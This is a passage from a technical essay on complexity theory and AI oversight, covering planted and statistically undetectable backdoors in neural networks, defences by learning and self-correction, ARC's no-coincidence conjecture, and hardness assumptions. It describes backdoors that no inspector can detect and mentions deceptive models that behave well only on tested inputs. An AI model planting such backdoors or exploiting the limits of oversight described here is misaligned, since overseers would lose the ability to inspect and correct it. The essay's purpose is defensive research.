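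If one-way functions don't exist, general learning methods do. Impagliazzo and Levin sketched one in 1990 and called it universal extrapolation. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) works it out in detail and derives several kinds of learning from it.

Universal extrapolation predicts how a sequence continues. It uses a machine that reads random bits, treats them as a program and runs that program for t steps. The machine computes an efficient function from random bits to outputs, so we can invert it if one-way functions don't exist. We recover random bits that would have produced the sequence so far, then run the program further to get the prediction. Short programs use fewer random bits, so they come up more often, and the method therefore favours simple explanations.

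Hirahara and Nanashima prove that without one-way functions, an efficient learner can predict labels almost as well as the best possible function. It needs a number of examples proportional to s/α², where s is the number of secret bits that determine the examples and α is the extra error allowed. The learner doesn't need to know what process generated the examples, as long as that process was efficient. An earlier method by Naor and Rothblum required the code of that process, so an attacker might have defeated it by keeping the code secret.

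The learner works on average over secrets that come from an efficient random process, and an efficient attacker's choice of D and f is such a process. Combining the learner with the voting method therefore gives an efficient defence of general circuits against efficient attackers in Pessiland, which Hirahara and Nanashima call "a wonderland for machine learning". This conclusion is an inference from the two sets of theorems.

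An attacker with far more computing power than the defender could still win, because the learner's running time grows exponentially with the "computational depth" of the secret. A string is computationally deep if nearly all the short programs that print it run for a very long time. Efficient processes almost never produce such strings, but an AI developer with thousands of times the overseer's computing power might.

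Heuristica is safer still, because an efficient learner there can learn every efficient function, not just typical ones, as long as the inputs come from an efficient sampler. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) prove this in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, assuming that NP is easy on average in the stricter sense, where algorithms may give up but never err. The result therefore holds however long the attacker took to find f. With direct checking, a stronger AI in Heuristica could search for the rare programs that defeat its overseer, but the voting method avoids this problem because the trigger is chosen at random.

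The number of examples limits how common the trigger can be. For a billion-bit model and an error rate of 10%, the learner needs about 10¹¹ examples, ignoring constant factors, so the altered inputs must have a total probability below about 2 × 10⁻¹². That is roughly the chance of guessing 39 random bits correctly.

### Inspecting the model itself

An overseer might prefer to reject a tampered model before using it. If one-way functions do not exist, Goldreich's theorem implies that the overseer can do this when tampered and clean models differ statistically, but the overseer has to know the attacker's process.

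The learning results remove this condition for an overseer with enough models to compare. The overseer labels each model by its source, trusted or suspect, then has the learner predict the labels. If the two kinds of model differ statistically, some function predicts the labels better than chance. If one-way functions don't exist, the learner will do nearly as well as that function, even if the overseer doesn't know how the attacker works. However, this takes many models from each source, and an overseer may have only one model.

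A trainer can hide a backdoor without relying on cryptography, although these results suggest otherwise. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can backdoor a large class of deep networks in a way that no test can reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these backdoors also give the trainer far more control over the network's outputs than anyone else can efficiently obtain.

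Goldreich's theorem does not apply because the tampered and clean models have almost the same distribution. Reading every weight doesn't help an inspector tell them apart, even in Algorithmica. Clean networks of this kind also contain inputs that the attacker could exploit, and the attacker's advantage is knowing where they are.

Hardness therefore affects how much advantage the backdoor gives the trainer, but not whether the overseer can detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an adversary with unlimited time could find the same inputs by exhaustive search. In Algorithmica, an efficient search would find them. In Heuristica and Pessiland, anyone who knows the procedure for planting the backdoor can reverse it from the finished network and usually recover a secret that works as well as the original. The overseer still can't tell whether the trainer planted a backdoor, but planting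 one no longer gives the trainer an advantage.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An overseer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can treat every model as if it had one. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on self-correction, a 1980s technique for getting right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong.

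Suppose a function should multiply its input by 7 and return the remainder after division by 101. An attacker has changed 10% of its answers. For the input 20, the right answer is 39, because 140 − 101 = 39, but the altered function returns 5. The overseer wants the right answer but doesn't know which answers are wrong.

The overseer picks a random number, say 63, and splits 20 into 63 and 58, since 63 + 58 = 121, which is 20 modulo 101. The function returns 37 for 63 and 2 for 58. For a linear function like this one, the answers for the parts add up to the answer for the whole, so the overseer gets 37 + 2 = 39.

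Each part on its own is a uniformly random number, so the function has only a 10% chance of giving a wrong answer for it. The sum is therefore right at least 80% of the time, whichever input the attacker targeted. If the overseer repeats this 15 times and takes the most common answer, the chance of error is below 0.5%.

Most data consist of real numbers within some range, and subtracting a random point can give a result outside that range. Goldwasser and colleagues instead draw two random points on a straight line through the input. Suppose the input is at position 0 on this line, and the model returns 26 at position 8 and 32 at position 10. A linear function with these values equals 2 at position 0. The overseer repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median of the results.

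This method magnifies small errors. If both values in the example could be off by 0.1, the result could be off by 0.9. The magnification grows with n, the number of input variables, because random points in many dimensions tend to lie far from the input. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, this is δ/2,000. But the number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the overseer needs no training data. Learning a linear function from scratch, by comparison, takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

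The attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the tolerance. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a modified method uses some clean examples to measure and subtract the resulting bias, so the attacker can no longer push the average answer for any input up or down.

The method extends to polynomials of degree d by using d + 1 points on a line, but the magnification grows to about (nd²)ᵈ. For 100 variables and degree 3, this is around 700 million, ignoring constant factors. Such a guarantee is of little use unless the model is almost perfectly accurate on most inputs.

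### What the overseer has to trust

The method requires the model to be accurate on most inputs and the right answers to be close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. The overseer can check the first condition with a few random examples but generally has to assume the second. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Goldwasser and colleagues show, no method can work for every task.

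These conditions are almost the reverse of those in Christiano and colleagues' game, where the attacker chooses the function and the distribution of inputs, and the trigger is chosen at random. Here the task arises naturally and the attacker chooses the input. This is closer to the tax office's problem, since Eve's customers submit whatever returns she recommends.

A more familiar defence, randomized smoothing, queries a model at points near the input and combines the answers. It works well against adversarial examples (inputs chosen to fool an honestly trained model) but does not protect against a malicious trainer, who can corrupt all the answers near a chosen input without lowering the model's overall accuracy. Self-correction is safe from this attack because it spreads its queries over the whole range of inputs.

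Goldwasser and colleagues can also clean an entire model when the right answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parities of subsets of those bits, and it is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is fairly large. The overseer queries the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, then estimates those weights from clean examples. An attacker can't remove a large weight without making the model noticeably inaccurate, so the cleaned model is essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

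For functions whose parities involve at most log₂ n bits each, such as decision trees of that depth, this takes polynomial time. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions from random examples alone, so a model that may have a backdoor can still save the overseer a lot of work.

### When detection is impossible but repair is not

Removing a backdoor can also help detect its use. If the corrected answer for an input differs from the model's own, the overseer has reason to be suspicious. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study when this works. They assume an honest trainer, so their results concern adversarial inputs rather than planted backdoors.

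A trainer publishes a model, and an attacker responds with an input. In defence by detection, the defender must flag any input on which the model is wrong. In defence by mitigation, the defender must either flag the input or give a correct answer to it. Neither defence may flag many ordinary inputs.

For classification, where each input has one right answer, detection and mitigation can each be turned into the other. A defender who can detect bad inputs passes on the model's answer for all the rest. A defender who can mitigate compares their own answer with the model's and flags the input if the two differ. This comparison fails for tasks such as writing, where two good answers may differ, so the defender would flag almost everything.

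Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not. The task's inputs vary in difficulty. Answering inputs up to level k takes about k training examples, and each correct answer is itself an input about √k levels higher. The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model's answer back to it, until the answer is an input slightly too hard for the model.

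A defender can answer this input with about 1,000 new examples, ignoring constant factors. But no efficient defender can recognise that the input is too hard, even with far more examples than the trainer used. The proof assumes strong cryptographic tools: encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short zero-knowledge arguments that anyone can check, and signatures that nobody can forge.

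The task is artificial, but it shows that overseers of generative models shouldn't make mitigation depend on detection. It may be better to use some fresh data or computing power on every answer. Gluch and Goldwasser warn that when the trainer is dishonest, it is unclear whether detection and mitigation are equivalent even for classification.

### Where the defender wins

The table is for general polynomial-size circuits. Its middle column covers the game with a random trigger, and its last column covers the backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues, which no test can reliably detect in any world.

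| World | Can an efficient defender recognise a random trigger? | What does an undetectable backdoor give the trainer? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Yes, however powerful the attacker | Nothing that others cannot find |
| Heuristica | Yes, if inputs come from an efficient sampler | Little, if others know how the trainer planted it |
| Pessiland | Yes, unless the attacker has far more computing power | Little, if others know how the trainer planted it |
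| Minicrypt | Not by learning; other methods remain open | Unknown |
| Cryptomania | Not by learning; other methods remain open | A large advantage, if lattice problems are hard |
| Obfustopia | No | A large advantage, if lattice problems are hard |

In Algorithmica, the defender can learn any circuit by searching for one of the permitted size that fits the examples, because this search is an NP problem. Pessiland is much better for the defender than for an overseer who checks programs directly, because attackers there can't use its many hard problems to make a function unpredictable. The defender may still be unable to tell how simple the function is. Hirahara and Nanashima prove in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* that NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate the length of the shortest program that predicts the function's labels well.

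Without assuming obfuscation, nobody has shown that general circuits are indefensible in Minicrypt or Cryptomania. In these worlds and in Obfustopia, an overseer can still insist on a restricted kind of model, such as a small decision tree. Self-correction works in all six worlds because it doesn't depend on any hardness assumption. It is the only one of these defences that protects against a trigger the attacker chooses, but it requires the overseer to know already that the right answers follow a simple pattern.

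## Explaining a network's behaviour from its weights

Running a network shows what it does only on the inputs someone tries. Its weights determine what it does on every input, including any that trigger hidden behaviour, so an overseer who could interpret them would not have to wait for such an input to appear. In his October 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson asks what an overseer can learn from the weights in polynomial time that running the network would not reveal.

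### What weights can hide

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant and applies an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If x and y are bits, such neurons can compute the basic operations of logic:

$$x\land y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1),\qquad x\lor y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x-y),\qquad \lnot x=1-x.$$

Any logical formula can be converted into a network of about the same size that outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether some input makes a network output 1 is therefore NP-hard, so a method that did this efficiently for every network would solve every problem in NP efficiently.

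That result concerns the worst case, and most networks may be easier. Obfuscation is a more specific threat, because if someone rewrote a network with indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient method could tell which of two equivalent networks they had started with. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what networks do. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) concludes that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. An earlier post, *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, discusses what this could mean for sensor tampering. A model might predict a reassuring camera picture because all is well or because someone has tampered with the camera, and an overseer might have no efficient way to tell which.

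### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's hope that explanations exist comes from mathematics. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians believe it. If the digit 3 made up 11%, they would expect to find a reason. Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

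The reason may be a heuristic argument instead of a proof. Such an argument estimates a quantity by assuming, for example, that two events are independent, and anyone who finds a connection between them can correct the estimate. ARC has tried to make these arguments precise enough for a computer to use. In an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, Filan (2023) describes one aim as mathematically defining a "mechanistic anomaly", a case where a network produces its usual output for an unusual reason.

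In 2023 researchers at ARC turned the principle into a formal conjecture, which Eric Neyman presented in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). Aaronson credits the question behind it to Paul Christiano, who was then at ARC. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate gives different outputs for different inputs. A circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice π, such that:

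- for every circuit C with the property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

To see why P is an outrageous coincidence, treat the outputs as random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is about

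$$\big(1-2^{-n}\big)^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^{n}}.$$

For n = 20, this is about one in 10^455,000. There are fewer than 10^70,000 random circuits of this size, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by luck. Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC with Paul Christiano, stresses this point, noting that ordinary luck needs no explanation, since if 1,024 possibilities each have a 1% chance, about ten will occur for no reason.

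### A coincidence with a visible reason

Some circuits have the property. ARC gives the example of a circuit that negates every bit, so an input ending in zeros produces an output ending in ones.

A slightly less obvious circuit shows how advice could work. Let n be 20, so the circuit has 60 wires and 400 layers. Suppose every gate on the last wire either always flips that bit or never does, and an odd number of gates flip it. The other 59 wires may be arbitrarily complicated. If the input ends in 20 zeros, the last bit starts as 0 and comes out as 1, so the output cannot end in 20 zeros.

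The advice only has to name the wire. The verifier then counts the flips among the 400 gates on that wire, which is enough to decide the question for about a trillion inputs. The chance that a random circuit has a wire that passes this check is below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, because only one in 35 of the possible gates on a given wire always leaves the bit unchanged or always flips it.

This verifier recognises one kind of structure. The conjecture is that a single verifier can recognise every kind of structure that gives a circuit the property, if it is given advice that identifies the structure.

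### Why the verifier may make mistakes

P is a coNP claim because a single counterexample refutes it, and the advice is the kind of short evidence that defines NP. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. This is because we can translate any formula D with n variables into a reversible circuit that flips the last n bits of its input unless the first n bits satisfy D. An input ending in zeros keeps those zeros exactly when its first n bits satisfy D, so the circuit has the property exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

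Most complexity theorists think that NP and coNP differ, but ARC does not need them to be equal, because V may accept some circuits without the property, provided that they are rare among random circuits. ARC gives an example where V has to make such mistakes, using circuits that ignore the first n bits and scramble the other 2n without any discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different inputs now matter, and the chance that none of them violates the property is about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits therefore have the property by chance, and V must accept them all. Their only recognizable structure is that the first n bits go unused. The 63% without the property share that structure, so V will accept them as well. This hardly affects the 99% requirement because a random circuit almost never leaves n wires untouched.

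ARC chose reversible circuits after simpler versions failed. One version used ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit always outputs 1. But deep random circuits often compute a constant function anyway, and a verifier could test the circuit on a few random inputs without needing advice. With reversible circuits, it takes about 2ⁿ random trials to find a counterexample.

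### Is the conjecture true?

ARC's main argument is that when chance cannot account for a circuit's property, something in the circuit's structure should. Neyman reports that ARC also picked small circuits at random from those with the property, and the structure responsible was immediately evident. However, the property is much less of a coincidence in small circuits, and there is less room for a complicated reason.

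Random circuits seem to lack structure. *Incompressibility and spectral gaps of random circuits* (2024) proves that a random reversible circuit with L gates on n wires almost certainly has no equivalent with fewer than about L/(n³ log n) gates. This supports the second half of the conjecture only for circuits deeper than the ones ARC suggests, which have too few gates for the bound to be informative.

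Aaronson is sceptical. He thinks that when a circuit or network has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be "totally inscrutable and obfuscated".

Deliberate obfuscation would not refute the conjecture, because the conjecture only requires that the advice exist. If someone obfuscates a circuit that has the property for a visible reason, the advice can consist of the original circuit, the reason, and the random bits the obfuscator used. The verifier then reruns the obfuscator and checks that the result matches the given circuit. Aaronson's doubt is harder to answer for circuits that are just as opaque but that nobody obfuscated, since they have no clear original to put in the advice.

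*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies versions in which V wrongly accepts as small a share of the circuits without the property as we like, although V's running time may grow exponentially as that share shrinks. If those versions seem implausible, that is another reason to doubt the original. The post's author leans towards thinking the original false, but points out that refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP.

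A proof may be impossible too. AISI lists proving the conjecture as an open problem, but ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle it if it is true. A proof would have to show that no circuit has the property by chance, however unlikely that would be. ARC thinks finding a particular verifier that probably works is more realistic. As of December 2026, no proof, refutation or counterexample seems to have appeared.

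### From circuits to random networks

Reversible circuits may differ from neural networks in important ways, so Aaronson states the question for a neural network with random weights that takes 2n bits and returns n numbers. The unlikely property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. An all-negative output represents a catastrophe.

This is a coincidence only if the network treats different inputs almost independently. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, determine when that happens. They consider very wide networks and follow the correlation between a neuron's values on two different inputs from layer to layer. If σ is the activation function and z is a standard normal random number, two uncorrelated inputs have the correlation

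$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]}$$

one layer later. For ReLU this is 1/π, or about 0.32. The correlation rises to 0.49 after two layers and 0.74 after five, and it keeps approaching 1, so a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output for every input. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU makes its average zero, and correlations then shrink: 0.5 becomes 0.43, then 0.36. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations die out exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has zero average in this sense. The tanh function, another common choice, qualifies as it stands.

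The guarantee is weaker than for reversible circuits, whose outputs have exponentially small dependence. Networks may need to be exponentially wide to match that. The paper's formal conjecture uses n input bits, in which case about 37% of random networks would have the property by chance, too many for a verifier that must reject 99% of random networks. With 2n input bits, as in Aaronson's talk, the property is again an outrageous coincidence.

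### Explanations that a program can use

ARC wants explanations meant for programs to read. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hoped-for explanation of a trillion-parameter network as having roughly a trillion parameters itself.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows why this could still help an overseer. Suppose a catastrophe requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation establishes that they are independent, the overseer can estimate the three probabilities from a few million samples in total and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without the explanation, the overseer would have to run the model about 10¹⁸ times to see one catastrophe.

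ARC's current goal, the matching sampling principle, is a general version of this. Estimating a network's average output from 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. Under the principle, every network has an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of its parameter count, that lets an estimator do at least as well in about the same time. The estimator must work "mechanistically", a term ARC has not fully defined. It must not rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones, because a deceptive model might behave well only on the inputs people test.

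By 2026, ARC had an estimator that beats sampling on average for multilayer networks with random weights. Trained networks are much harder. In 2025, ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial case in which someone has to identify structure and give it to the estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

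### Could a digest replace the training record?

If obfuscation can make finished weights unreadable, an overseer might do better to watch the training. ARC plans to record each piece of structure as training adds it to the weights. A complete record of training explains the weights in a sense. For example, the rules of Go, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight of a system like AlphaZero, but learning anything about the network from this short description requires repeating the whole training run.

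Aaronson credits Neyman with a question about how much of the training record an overseer needs. Let x be the training data and all the random choices made in training, and let f(x) be the trained model, where f is efficient to compute. If the model has n bits, x might have n². Some properties depend only on the model but may be easy to compute only for someone who also has x. The question is whether there is always a digest of x, efficient to compute and only about as long as the model, from which all these properties are easy to compute.

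Aaronson's candidate for a counterexample comes from RSA encryption. In a small example using 8,633, the product of 89 and 97, "training" means raising 5 to the power x and keeping the remainder after division by 8,633. If x is 1,000,000, the model is the number 4,814. One property of this model is the remainder when 3ˣ is divided by 8,633, which is 2,292.

Anyone who has x can compute this by repeated squaring. In principle, the model also determines it. The powers of 5 repeat every 1,056 steps, so 4,814 fixes x up to multiples of 1,056, and adding such a multiple to x doesn't change the result because the powers of 3 also repeat after 1,056 steps. But someone who has only the model must work out a suitable exponent from 4,814, and no publicly known method for ordinary computers does this efficiently when the numbers are large.

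The remainder of x after division by 1,056, which is 1,024, is a perfect digest of x. Ten squarings, starting from 3, are then enough to find the remainder of 3ˣ after division by 8,633, and the same digest works for any other base that shares no factor with 8,633. The period 1,056 is the least common multiple of 88 and 96, which are each one less than a prime factor of 8,633. When the number is instead a product of two large secret primes, nobody knows how to compute this digest, or another that does the same job, without factoring the product.

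The example depends on factoring being hard and would fail against a large quantum computer. Even if factoring is hard, nobody has proved that every other digest fails. In a comment on the talk, the cryptographer Geoffroy Couteau proposed a version that uses encryption thought to resist quantum computers. Aaronson objected that somebody must first create an encrypted key and keep the key itself secret. A real training record would include that step. In the RSA version, by contrast, anyone can pick a large number at random without knowing its factors.

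ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle resembles a positive answer to Neyman's question. According to this version, a second algorithm can track the training and build the explanation in time proportional to the training time. But the explanation only has to help estimate the network's average outputs about as accurately as sampling would. The RSA example does not contradict this, because the remainder of 3ˣ is not an average output.

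### Both questions become easy without one-way functions

The digest question has a simple answer in Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland. Without one-way functions, an overseer can start from a typical model f(x) and recover some training record x′ that would have produced it. The properties depend only on the model, so x′ is as useful as x, and the weights serve as their own digest. (In Algorithmica this works for every model, typical or not.)

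The no-coincidence conjecture also appears to hold in these three worlds, for circuits deep enough that their outputs are nearly independent and for a verifier that may use random numbers. Consider the function that takes a random circuit and an input ending in n zeros, and returns the circuit and the last n bits of its output. Inverting this function means finding an input ending in n zeros for which the circuit's output ends in a given n-bit target. Without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can do this for most random circuits and random targets. The all-zeros target is no harder than a random one, because adding NOT gates to the end of a random circuit changes the target and leaves the circuit just as random. The verifier can therefore search for an input that violates the property. It will find one for nearly every random circuit and never for a circuit with the property, so it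 needs no advice.

This argument is an inference from the definitions. If it is right, refuting the conjecture would show that one-way functions exist, a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. The argument also shows that the conjecture could be true for a reason unrelated to explanations, since a verifier's unsuccessful search reveals nothing about the circuit's structure. ARC acknowledges that its formal statement might be true for unsatisfying reasons.

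In Minicrypt and the worlds beyond it, both questions are open. Aaronson's candidate requires factoring to be hard, which would put us in Cryptomania at least. In Obfustopia, every surprising circuit may have an explanation, but the explanation may be impossible to find from the finished circuit. One example is the obfuscated circuit whose advice includes the obfuscator's random bits.

### What an answer would tell interpretability researchers

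Dunbar and Aaronson take no side on the conjecture in their paper. They say that a proof would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. They say a refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, in which case researchers should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says that a refutation might lead it to stop believing that networks are explainable and to change direction, unless the problem was in how the conjecture was worded.

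However, the conjecture could be false even if all the networks that people train had good explanations. It requires advice for every circuit with the property, so a few bizarre circuits of each size without such advice would be enough to refute it.

But a proof would not show how to find the advice. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who had just returned as the group's executive director, considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself, which gradient descent does when it trains a network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

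## How well the hardness assumptions are holding up

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Every guarantee that depends on one-way functions, lattices or noisy equations therefore rests on unproven assumptions. The main evidence for these assumptions is that many people have tried and failed to find efficient algorithms for the underlying problems. AI models are now also being used in the search, and since October 2026 they have refuted one famous hardness assumption, produced a new attack on a family of lattice problems, and found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

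### Is P different from NP?

P versus NP was still open on 28 November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reviewed recent progress. No solution seems to have appeared in the following week. Most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. Basu and Sabin quote Aaronson, who wrote in the week of their article that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

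Anthropic and OpenAI had each just proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums over every way of picking one number from each row and column. A short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the determinant, and the conjecture is that no sequence of polynomial length computes the permanent. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that an n × n permanent needs at least about

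$$2^{(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

operations, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial, but only just. At n = 1,000,000, Anthropic's is about 2⁵⁴, while the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations.

Since the late 1970s, researchers have treated VP ≠ VNP as an easier problem to try before P ≠ NP. It does not imply P ≠ NP, because a computer can look at the individual bits of a number as well as add and multiply.

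A proof of P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica unless efficient randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem. Most researchers think that deterministic algorithms can efficiently solve any problem that randomised ones can, a conjecture known as P = BPP. Aaronson notes that OpenAI's October release did not include a proof of either conjecture, "surely not for lack of trying". Even with both proofs, an overseer would not know whether one-way functions exist.

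A proof that P equals NP might also change little at first. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice, because the algorithm for breaking it might be too slow to use.

### Attempts to merge the worlds

Researchers can narrow down the possibilities without settling P versus NP by proving that two neighbouring worlds are the same. If average-case hardness always led to one-way functions, for example, Pessiland could not exist. Much of the recent progress uses time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how far a program can compress a string if it must also be able to unpack it quickly. For a string x and a time limit t,

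$$K^{t}(x)=\min\{\,|\Pi| : \text{the program } \Pi \text{ prints } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps}\,\}.$$

A very short program can print a string of 1,000 zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1,000-bit strings can be printed by such a program. Deciding whether some program of at most s bits prints a string x within t steps is an NP problem when t is polynomial in the length of x, because the program itself is a certificate that can be checked by running it.

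Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is hard to compute on average, a result that Monroe (2026) discusses in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*. "Hard" here means only that every efficient algorithm is wrong on some noticeable share of random strings.

To see why the two are connected, consider a function that takes a program, runs it for t steps, and returns the program's length and whatever it printed. If one-way functions don't exist, we can invert this function on typical outputs. Given a string and a length, we can then find a program of that length that prints the string, and trying each length in turn gives Kᵗ. Conversely, if one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. A generator's output has a short program, consisting of the generator and the seed, while a random string almost never has one. An algorithm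 that computed Kᵗ reliably would tell them apart. (Liu and Pass need a special generator whose outputs are common enough that an algorithm cannot be wrong on all of them and still be right nearly everywhere.)

The theorem reduces the existence of cryptography to the hardness of one problem on one natural distribution. To merge Pessiland with Minicrypt, someone would have to show that if any NP problem is hard on average, then computing Kᵗ on random strings is too.

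Heuristica is the other world that researchers hope to eliminate. They have made more progress with a version of it that concerns the whole polynomial hierarchy, in which every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average but some are hard in the worst case. Excluding this version is a necessary first step towards excluding Heuristica itself. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that if the whole hierarchy is easy on average, then randomised algorithms can solve every problem in it, on every input, in time

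$$2^{O(n/\log n)}.$$

Equivalently, if some problem in the hierarchy takes longer than this in the worst case, then some problem in it is hard on average. With n = 1,000 and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Hirahara's theorem therefore limits how hard the rare hard cases can be in this version of Heuristica, but a case that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps is still far too hard to solve.

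Goldberg and colleagues showed in October 2026 exactly what would close the remaining gap. They consider two compression problems whose programs may use random bits and consult an oracle for the polynomial hierarchy. Suppose x is a string of n = 1,000 bits and the time limit t is 10¹² steps. An algorithm must output yes if some program of s bits prints x within the limit, and no if even slightly longer programs cannot print x within a larger limit. In the standard version, the larger limit is a polynomial in t, such as t², or 10²⁴ steps. In the mild version, it is t plus a polynomial in n, such as 10¹² + 10⁶ steps. The algorithm may output either answer when neither condition holds. The mild version is harder because it leaves fewer such cases.

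The standard version has an efficient algorithm exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the mild version has one exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Excluding this version of Heuristica therefore requires a gap reduction, which shows that an efficient algorithm for the standard version yields one for the mild version. Goldberg and colleagues remove the gap entirely for algorithms that only have to work on typical inputs. For algorithms that must always work, they construct an oracle that makes the standard version easy and the mild version hard, so no relativizing proof can remove the gap.

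Similar barriers make it hard to rule out Pessiland. Wee's oracle world of keys and locks showed that no relativizing proof can derive one-way functions from average-case hardness. That left open whether quantum cryptography, which may not need one-way functions, could exist in every such world. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues answered this in *Quantum Pessiland* with two oracle worlds where NP is hard on average even for quantum computers with polynomial-size advice. One world has almost no quantum cryptography. In the other, ordinary computers can sample from every distribution that quantum computers can.

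These oracle worlds show which kinds of proof will fail, but are poor evidence about what is true. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) proves a statement about the speed of exhaustive search that is true for real computers but false for those with access to a random oracle. The proof builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

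### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves NP-complete problems. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the much stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. 3SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas made of clauses joined by "and", with at most three variables in each clause. Hundreds of papers relied on ETH to argue that known algorithms for other problems were close to the best possible.

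On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had refuted ETH, and Anthropic's model produced a refutation the same month. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the solutions of a 3SAT formula in time

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The fraction log log n/√(log n) tends to zero, so for any ε the exponent eventually drops below εn. But it falls extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant taken as 1, the fraction is exactly 1 at n = 65,536, so there is no saving at all. At n = 1,000,000, log n is about 19.93, and the fraction is

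$$\frac{\log_2 19.93}{\sqrt{19.93}}\approx\frac{4.317}{4.464}\approx 0.967.$$

| Method | Steps for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Trying every setting of the variables | 2^1,000,000 |
| The new bound, with a constant of 1 | About 2^967,000 |
| Randomised 3SAT algorithms known before 2026 | About 2^386,000 |
| A hypothetical algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps | About 2^199 |

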